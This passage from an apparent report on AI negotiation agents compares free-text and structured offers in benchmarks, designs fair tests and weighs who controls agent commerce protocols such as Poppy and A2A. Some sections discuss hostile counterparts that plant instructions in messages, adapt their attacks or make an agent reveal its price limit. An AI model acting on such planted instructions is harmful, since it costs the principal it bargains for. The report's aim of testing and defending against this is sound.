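An agent can also misuse useful information that it gets from text. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with TERMS-Bench, in which a simulated counterpart chooses its price before a language model puts the decision into words. The counterpart has a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive temperament.

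The wording gave clues to the counterpart's temperament in some negotiations and few or none in others. The counterpart's rules for choosing prices did not depend on whether the wording gave clues, so an agent that ignored the wording should have done equally well in both cases, while one that read it intelligently should have done better with the clues.

All 13 models did worse with them. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points of the surplus for GPT-5.4 to 7.2 for GPT-5.5, or 36 cents to $2.88 in the camera sale. For nine of the models, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly wording led agents to concede too much and that pressure made their play brittle.

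They repeated the test with price histories for 831 products sold on Amazon, which gave each agent a reference price. The penalty shrank for all 11 models they retested, though eight still did worse with the clues. An agent with a reference price has less reason to be guided by the other side's tone.

The agent read a message every round in both versions, and only the content of the messages differed. The counterpart's published formulas also depend on the agent's offers and the passing of time, so a good argument or question probably gained the agent nothing. The experiment therefore measured one drawback of text and gave its benefits little chance to appear.

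### Conversation against a formal protocol

Albayaydh and Zhao compared ordinary conversation with a complete set of bargaining rules. They used the same division task as the earlier example of the workshop's machine hours and shelves, where the best joint value is $400 and an equal split is worth $300. Two small models from Meta's Llama family each played 30 negotiations in three conditions: free conversation, structured messages, and structured messages with a program that checked them.

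| Model | Condition | Recorded agreements | Efficiency of those deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured and checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured and checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

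The difference in agreement rates is weak evidence that structured offers produce more agreements. In an earlier run with Llama 3.1, the program that searched conversations for an acceptance recorded only 70% agreement. After the researchers corrected the program, a new run gave 90%. Two of that run's three failures were the agreements in unusual wording described earlier, so the true figure is about 97%. The apparent advantage of structured offers therefore fell from 30 percentage points to three, mostly because of the software correction. With Llama 4 Scout, conversation failed in two of 30 attempts and structured offers failed in none, a gap that chance could easily produce.

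Llama 4 Scout's higher efficiency with structured messages is harder to dismiss, but it could come from clearer instructions. The conversation prompt only asked the agents to find a division both found acceptable, while the structured prompts also set out the rules and the permitted messages. If the scoring fault in the published sample program also affected the full experiment, some of the efficiency figures are wrong as well.

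Albayaydh and Zhao say their most robust finding is that checking made results more consistent. With Llama 3.1, the standard deviation fell from 15.2 points to 8.3, a drop that chance would rarely produce. With Llama 4 Scout, it fell from 6.6 to 5.8, and in samples of 30, chance would produce a gap that large about half the time. Consistency also matters little unless the deals are valuable, since two agents that always divided everything equally would score 75% with no variation.

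Their auction experiment tested whether agents bid their true value when that is their best strategy. One bidder valued the item at 90, and its rivals valued it at 40 and 65. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 did so once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The bidder with the highest value still won every time, because even 75 was more than either rival's value, so both models would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only efficiency. Against rivals with values closer to 90, Llama 3.1's bids could have lost the item or won it at a loss.

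In a third task, three agents had to agree how to divide five jobs. They agreed once in 24 attempts, at 52.2% efficiency. The task can't be used to compare formats, because a gap in the code gave the agents the same strict message format in every condition. All three agents also had to settle on an identical list within six rounds, which may have been too hard for a small model in any format.

### Why the results differ

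The comparisons measure different outcomes. Liang and Xu's efficiency figure covers both sides' gains, while Zhang and colleagues measured only what the tested agent got. Text can raise efficiency but leave the tested agent worse off, for instance if a friendly message from the other side helps close the deal at a price that favours that side.

The comparisons also differ in what they changed. Liang and Xu removed the messages and kept everything else. Zhang and colleagues made the messages less informative, and Albayaydh and Zhao replaced conversation with a protocol and new instructions. Only Liang and Xu's comparison directly tests whether a designer should remove a text field from an existing form.

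The agents also had little to tell each other. The only private information was the level of demand in the supply contracts and each side's valuation in the house sale. Neither task had an equivalent of the camera's spare lens, which one side has to mention before the other can ask for it. The small average effect is therefore good evidence about standard goods but weak evidence about complicated ones. In the eBay experiment, text saved some deals between people, but there too the permitted offers contained only a price.

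The tests also differ in whom the agent negotiates with. Some use a copy of the agent, which shares its habits, and others use a simulated counterpart that always follows a formula. GPT-4o-mini reached agreement in 90.8% of Liang and Xu's negotiations with text but in only 52.2% of the feasible negotiations in TERMS-Bench, so even a result as basic as a model's agreement rate may not carry over from one test to another.

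None of these comparisons includes an attacker who plants instructions in a message. TERMS-Bench comes closest, with a counterpart that bargains hard and writes in a pressuring tone. Most models got their lowest surplus against it, but its offers and its words changed together, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the words. The experiments that planted instructions, such as those by Bansal and colleagues and by Vaccaro and colleagues, had no condition without messages. The evidence for the benefits of text and the evidence for its dangers therefore come from separate experiments, with different models and different goods.

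### A fair test

A fair test would change only the text channel and run both formats against ordinary and hostile counterparts, giving four conditions. In the camera sale, the agents would exchange binding offers in all four, and in two of them each offer would also carry a message.

Every condition should keep the binding offers, so that no program is needed to infer from a conversation whether it ended in a deal. The agents should also have the same private space to reason before each move. Otherwise, removing the messages might also remove the only place where a weaker model does its arithmetic, and the resulting errors would look like an effect of losing the channel. The limits, the time allowed and the order of play should match too. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer's average share varied between 40% and 71% depending only on which side the prompt described as patient, so a small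 difference in the prompts could hide the effect of the messages.

Some tasks should give the agents a reason to use free text. In one third of the sales, the agents might negotiate only a price. Another third might involve a useful fact that the form leaves out, such as the spare lens, and in the rest no deal would be possible. A further condition could replace free text with typed questions and answers, to test whether a better form provides the same benefit.

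Each model should play both buyer and seller, against other models as well as itself. In TERMS-Bench, 12 of the 13 models took a larger share of the surplus in their deals as sellers than as buyers, so testing only one role would be misleading. A simple program is also a useful comparison. In the same benchmark, a program that always conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its limit earned 38.7% of the surplus, twice as much as GPT-4o-mini.

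The hostile counterpart needs the most careful design. It should be able to rewrite its attack after each failure, as a real attacker would. It also needs ways to attack when it can send only numbers, such as opening at an extreme price or waiting for a predictable agent to concede. If its only attack is planting instructions in text, the numbers-only conditions will look perfectly safe because it has no way to attack in them.

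The main measures are the following:

- Efficiency, with failed deals counted as zero.
- The share of the surplus that each side receives.
- The proportion of agreements that lose money for one side.
- The success of attacks, measured by what they cost the principal.

The last measure requires a comparison with an ordinary counterpart that has the same limits as the hostile one. If the buyer pays $78 to an ordinary seller and $97 to a hostile one, the attack cost him $19. An attack that makes his agent reveal its limit but leaves the price at $78 costs him nothing in this sale, but it may cost him in the next. Testers should record such leaks separately.

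The four conditions then give a direct answer for a particular market. Suppose the buyer's average gains were as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Ordinary counterpart | Hostile counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| With text | $19.50 | $12.00 |
| Numbers only | $18.90 | $17.00 |

Free text earns the buyer 60 cents in an ordinary sale and costs him $5 in a hostile one. If a fraction *h* of counterparts is hostile, he should prefer numeric offers only when 5*h* is greater than 0.6 × (1 − *h*), or *h* is above about 11%. If his agent often had to discover things like the spare lens, text might be worth $5 in an ordinary sale, and he should keep it unless more than half of his counterparts were hostile. Testing with only ordinary counterparts isn't enough to calculate either threshold.

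### How many negotiations to run

Small samples can't detect the differences that matter here. Suppose a designer wants to detect a fall in agreement from 98.9% to 96.4%, the change that Liang and Xu found. By the usual convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. The number of negotiations needed in each condition is roughly

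7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two agreement rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates, as (1.96 + 0.84)². The term in square brackets is 0.0109 + 0.0347, or 0.0456. The squared difference is 0.025², or 0.000625. The result is about 570 negotiations per condition, or nearly 2,300 for all four.

A format whose true agreement rate is 96.4% has a one-in-three chance of showing no failures in 30 negotiations. Detecting smaller differences takes far larger samples, such as about 2,500 negotiations per condition for a fall from 98.9% to 97.9%.

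Other measures need different sample sizes. Flagship models agreed every time in both formats, so a test of those models has to compare efficiency. Judging by the variation in Liang and Xu's results, detecting the flagship models' efficiency loss of 0.6 points would take about 850 negotiations per condition. Loss-making deals are easier to study in weak models, which make them often. About 210 agreements per condition would be enough to detect a fall from 19.2% to 9.6%. Testing whether text has a different effect against hostile counterparts takes twice as many negotiations per condition as a simple comparison of two formats, for a difference of the same size.

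A designer can reduce these numbers by reusing the same sales in every condition, with the same limits and the same side opening, so that the differences between easy and hard sales largely cancel out. TERMS-Bench reuses its scenarios across models this way.

Testing more models can reveal effects that repeated runs of the same models would miss. If Liang and Xu had left out GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B, they would have found almost no loss of efficiency, however many times they ran the other seven. But testing more models also raises the risk of false alarms. Nine separate tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The designer should therefore choose the main measure in advance and apply a stricter standard to results for single models. The shifts in buyer share for GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash would meet that standard, but the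 small shift for Gemini-3-Pro would not.

If all 570 attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. That limit applies only to the kinds of attack tested, so the designer should repeat the test when attackers find a new method or when a principal changes the model behind its agent.

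## Deciding who sets the protocol

A firm can use a fair test to find which format serves it best, but it often has no say in which one is used. A shop that sells through a large marketplace, or to customers who use Meta's agent, has to follow rules that another company wrote. Through those rules, that company can change what each side earns, even if it makes no offers itself.

### Shifting value through the rules

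A protocol can favor one side by deciding who makes the offers. In a market where buyers' and sellers' price limits are spread evenly from $0 to $100, a seller who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer gains twice as much as the buyer. A protocol can give one side this role by leaving out a field. The first version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol had no field for proposing a lower price, so the merchant made every offer.

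A platform that sets the protocol can also favor one side by deciding who sees past bids. Suppose the camera's seller makes one final offer and knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. If her limit is $60, she does best to ask $80, and a buyer with a limit of $100 gains $20. If the platform shows her that he bid $95 for the same model last week, she asks $95 instead and he gains $5.

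Defaults matter more when agents can't adjust the price to offset them. Suppose delivery costs $8 and the form charges it to the buyer. Agents that haggle and split the $32 surplus left after delivery equally will settle on $76 for the camera, plus delivery. If the form charged the seller, they would settle on $84, and each side would still gain $16. But if the platform also fixes the price at $80, the default determines which side bears the $8.

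Ranking can be worth a lot to sellers because the agents in Magentic Marketplace usually took the first proposal they received. Suppose two sellers have identical cameras and neither will accept less than $60. One asks $80 and the other $78, and 80% of buyers' agents choose whichever camera is listed first. Listing the $80 camera first instead of second costs the average buyer $1.20. Its seller gains an average of $12 more for every buyer who searches, so she would pay the platform well for the position.

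The protocol's author can also decide who may take part. In the earlier second-price auction, three buyers valued the camera at $100, $85 and $70, and the winner paid $85. If the platform excludes the second buyer's agent, the first buyer still wins but pays only $70. If it excludes the first buyer's agent instead, the second buyer wins and pays $70, and the surplus falls from $40 to $25.

### Who controls the main standards

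In June 2025, Google gave the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Companies can use A2A without certification, according to AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition* (2026). In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation had set up with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block (Linux Foundation, 2025).

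Under30CEO's *AI Agent Interoperability Gets a Neutral Home at Last* (2026) reports that this foundation has more than 250 members, up from 49 at its launch. It lists Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the top-tier members, but no consumer group. Shared control makes it harder for Google to change A2A for its own benefit, but does less to protect shops and shoppers from a change that suits all the large technology companies.

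Google has also given up sole control of its Agent Payments Protocol by donating it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys (The Paypers, *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*). Google and Mastercard also donated a companion standard for keeping a tamper-proof log of what a user authorised an agent to do.

Checkout has several competing standards. OpenAI and Stripe wrote the Agentic Commerce Protocol, while Google and Shopify wrote the Universal Commerce Protocol, according to The Letter Two's *Shopify and Google Develop New Open Protocol* (2026). Microsoft's Copilot runs on Google and Shopify's protocol (ProjectVRM, 2026). Visa has its own Trusted Agent Protocol, in which approved agents sign their requests so merchants can recognise them.

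Stripe and Shopify, two of the larger intermediaries, support both Visa's protocol and the newer one from Sierra and Meta, as Dina (2026) points out in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*. They can wait to see which standard wins. A small shop has to pay for each connection itself or let a company such as Shopify choose for it.

### The Personal Agent Protocol

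Sierra, which makes AI agents for customer service, and Meta announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, on 6 October 2026. It governs how a person's agent gains access to a company. The company publishes a file at a fixed address on its website, with instructions for starting a session and signing in, and a list of what agents can use. An agent can begin as a guest, but for anything that involves an account, the user normally signs in on the company's page and decides whether the agent may view the account, change it or both.

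The Personal Agent Protocol website gives the example of a hotel. Any agent may search for rooms, an agent whose user has signed in may see reservations, and an agent needs the user's approval to book a room. The company also decides which agents to admit.

Poppy has no common format for offers. Each company keeps its own schema for the programs that agents can call, and the company may let agents talk to its own agent in text combined with structured data. A camera shop could therefore use Poppy to haggle through a strict form or in free text. Either way, the shop would choose the format and the buyer's agent would have to adapt.

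Adoption has been fast because a few companies could enable the protocol for many others. Sierra's *Bret Taylor*, a page about its co-founder, dates version 1.0 to 13 November and says the protocol is enabled for every merchant on Shopify and everyone who uses Muse, Meta's personal agent. Taylor also sits on OpenAI's board. The protocol now has more than 100 design partners, and PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* lists OpenAI and Visa among them.

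PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reports that on 17 November the files of three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury still used version 0.4 instead of the announced version 1.0. An agent that supports only version 1.0 can't read those files. The merchants did not have to do anything to join, and they may not know that some agents can't use their files.

Anyone may copy and modify the specification under the Apache License 2.0. But Muse looks for a Poppy file on every site it visits, so a shop would gain little from a modified version that Muse did not recognise. The protocol's home page lists no foundation or voting rule. A design partner can ask for changes, though this gives it less influence than a vote would. HealthEx (2026), a health-data company, says it will ask for changes for healthcare.

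Both founders could benefit from the design. Meta runs an agent that needs access to companies, and Sierra sells agents that companies can use to answer it. The protocol may still be good, but its founders have less reason to care about a shop that would rather publish a simple price list and deal with no agents.

### The Legal Context Protocol

Payment records show how much money changed hands but may not show what the parties agreed. The Legal Context Protocol, launched on 24 June 2026, links a payment to the terms of sale. The seller publishes a file that points to the terms. Before paying, the buyer's agent retrieves them and calculates a hash, a value that changes if anyone alters the text. If the hash matches the one quoted for the transaction, the agent records it with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can recalculate the hash from its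 copy to show which terms applied.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* states that this makes an agreement provable but does not make it enforceable. The association, which runs arbitration and mediation services, stewards the protocol with the technology company Integra Ledger. Founding contributors include Google, IBM and the payments company Circle. The specification uses the same open licence as Poppy, and the stewards say they designed its governance to move to a neutral foundation.

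At the lowest of the Legal Context Protocol's four levels, an agent that proceeds with a purchase consents to the published terms without signing anything. The protocol's documentation describes a version of the software from Integra that includes dispute resolution backed by the association. A company that installs this version unchanged may therefore send cases by default to the association, which is one of the standard's stewards. The standard does not require this, and its Level 4 lets companies choose among several kinds of enforcement, including other arbitrators and payments held until delivery.

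### The case for letting a platform set the rules

A common format saves work. If 20 companies make shopping agents and 100 shops each use a different format, they need up to 2,000 separate connections. With one format, each of the 120 companies has to support it only once. The specification for AP2, Google's payment protocol, warns that without a common protocol the industry faces a "fragmented and insecure ecosystem".

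A platform can also enforce its rules, for example by holding the payment until the camera arrives or suspending a seller who lies about the battery. Two strangers who meet through an open protocol may have no practical way to enforce their deal, even if they have a complete record of it.

Fraud control is another reason. PYMNTS found that only 23% of merchants can clearly identify traffic from AI agents. Visa argues in Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* (2025) that merchants need to tell trusted agents from malicious bots, and that their current defences can block legitimate purchases. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* quotes a similar argument from Stripe, which wants businesses to have a standard way to recognise their customers' agents.

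*The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by the economists Peyman Shahidi, John Horton and colleagues, gives another reason for a platform to set the protocol, and it matters more as agents become cheaper. Agents reduce the cost of searching, communicating and making contracts, but they can also cause congestion. If enquiries are free, a buyer's agent may as well question 1,000 camera sellers, and each seller's agent then has to work out which enquiries are serious. A platform can limit enquiries or charge a small deposit for each. A single seller can't do this as easily, because buyers would go to other sellers.

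### The case against

The same platform can charge a commission, and even a modest one takes a large part of the surplus. On a camera sold for $78, a 10% fee is $7.80, almost a fifth of the $40 that the two sides gain. The fee also prevents some sales. If the buyer will pay up to $84 and the seller wants at least $80, the deal would create a surplus of $4, but any price they could agree on would carry a fee of at least $8.

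Lock-in lets a platform raise its fee later. Suppose a shop sells 10,000 items a year and would have to spend $20,000 to move to another platform. Its current platform could charge up to $2 more per sale for a year before moving would have saved the shop money. Under30CEO makes the same point about software suppliers, which have little reason to keep prices low when they know their customers can't easily move.

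*The Agentic Economy* (2025), by David Rothschild and colleagues, distinguishes unscripted interactions, which depend on technology, from unrestricted ones, which depend on market structure and governance. An open web of agents would let anyone's agent deal with anyone else's, while in an "agentic walled garden" a platform decides who may deal with whom. Replacing free text with structured offers makes interactions somewhat more scripted but does not restrict which agents can deal with each other. A platform that says it must exclude outside agents because free text is dangerous should therefore explain why it does not let them use structured offers instead.

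Amazon's treatment of Muse shows how security and profit motives can mix. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site in September 2026, saying that it had not authorised the agent and that Muse collected customers' credentials without identifying itself. These objections are reasonable, and Poppy partly answers them. But AdExchanger's *Amazon Muses On A New Agentic Shopping Policy; Google Offers Some Transparency* (2026) reports that the two companies' talks about lifting the block depend on search results and advertising, a business worth more than $68 billion to Amazon. Amazon also has its own shopping agent.

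Jolyen (2026), in *Amazon and Meta Reportedly Discuss Muse AI Shopping Integration*, summarises further concerns inside Amazon that customers may complain to the retailer when an outside agent orders the wrong item, and that another company would stand between Amazon and its shoppers. Amazon would bear the consequences of someone else's mistake if customers blamed it for wrong orders. Having another company in between mainly threatens Amazon's position, and a customer might welcome it.

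A small retailer has less choice than a well-known company about whether to admit outside agents. JPMorgan Chase has also blocked them from customer accounts, but Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) argues that businesses without such well-known brands risk losing sales to competitors that admit agents. The article describes a product that helps companies admit agents, so its argument also serves the product's seller. Still, a shop whose customers can easily buy elsewhere is in a poor position to refuse an agent that many of them use.

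Data on bids can also give a platform an unfair advantage. A platform that sees every refused offer can estimate people's limits far better than any one trader can. If it also sells cameras, it can use those estimates to set its own prices. The owner of a popular personal agent sees even more, including what each user asked for and which sellers the agent rejected. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that Meta has said nothing users tell Muse will reach its advertising systems. That assurance does not rule out using the same information to rank shops or set fees.

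### What existing law covers

Under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which the American Arbitration Association cites, two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the terms. A principal therefore can't assume that a default is harmless because nobody read it.

The law on access is less settled. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a shopping agent that used customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon argued that the agent entered its systems without authorisation and hid that it was an AI agent. The case raises the question of whether a customer's permission is enough when the site has refused. US antitrust law seldom forces a company to deal with a rival, so a shopper's agent has no general right to access shopping sites.

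The European Union's Digital Markets Act goes further, though only for the very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, including Amazon's marketplace. Three of its rules bear directly on agents:

- A gatekeeper may not rank its own products and services above similar ones from others.
- It may not use non-public data from its business users, or from their customers, to compete with those businesses.
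- It must let users pass their data to a third party of their choice, free of charge and continuously.

The last rule could help an agent read its buyer's purchase history, but it does not oblige the gatekeeper to accept an order from that agent. None of the three rules applies to a smaller marketplace, even one that dominates the trade in used cameras.

AdExchanger reports that, from December 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority requires Google to give two weeks' notice of changes that affect search performance. A similar rule for an agent marketplace would give sellers time to test their software against a new ranking, but it would not stop the marketplace from adopting an unfair one.

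Competition law also limits what the members of a standards body may do together. Rivals may agree on the fields of an offer, but not on the prices that go in them. A standard can make price-fixing easier even without an agreement on prices, for instance by requiring every seller to publish its past bids.

### Checks before adopting a protocol

A firm should first find out who can change the rules. For this it needs the charter of the body that sets the protocol, because it can't tell from the licence or the number of members. The charter should state who votes, how many votes pass a change, whether the founders can outvote or block everyone else, and how long old versions remain valid. The incompatible Poppy files show why this matters even when nobody intends any harm. If no charter exists, the firm can ask its platform for a contract that guarantees notice of changes, though a small shop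 may not get one.

A regulator should next check whether an agent can connect without a certificate. Even when a protocol is open, the companies that use it can refuse agents. Descope's software for Poppy, for example, can identify an agent that has not registered in advance, but each company still decides whether to let that agent in. Visa's protocol relies on approved agents from the start. Certification keeps out some fraud, so the regulator need not object to it in itself, but it should ask who grants the certificate, what it costs, how long it takes, and whether a refused applicant receives reasons and can appeal. If the certifier runs a competing agent, someone else should hear the appeal.

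An independent auditor should also be able to check the mechanism. The auditor can inspect sealed bids in confidence and recalculate the results, so the platform does not have to publish the bids.

A regulator can also test the ranking from outside. It could list identical cameras at the same price, one from the platform's own shop and one from an independent seller, and record which comes first. If the order were random and fair, each would come first half the time. About 200 independent searches would give an 80% chance of detecting a platform that puts its own listing first 60% of the time. The regulator has to vary the buyer accounts it uses, because a platform that recognises a test account can rank fairly for that account alone.

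Finally, the firm should plan how to leave a platform before it joins. It needs its own copies of the schema, the signed offers and the terms of each deal, in a form that other software can read. The Legal Context Protocol helps with the terms, since both sides keep a copy. A seller's ratings are harder to move, because another platform may not trust them. The most convincing way to check what the firm would lose by moving is to run a small share of its sales through a second channel for a month. This duplicates some work, but it also gives the firm an alternative if the first platform raises its fee.
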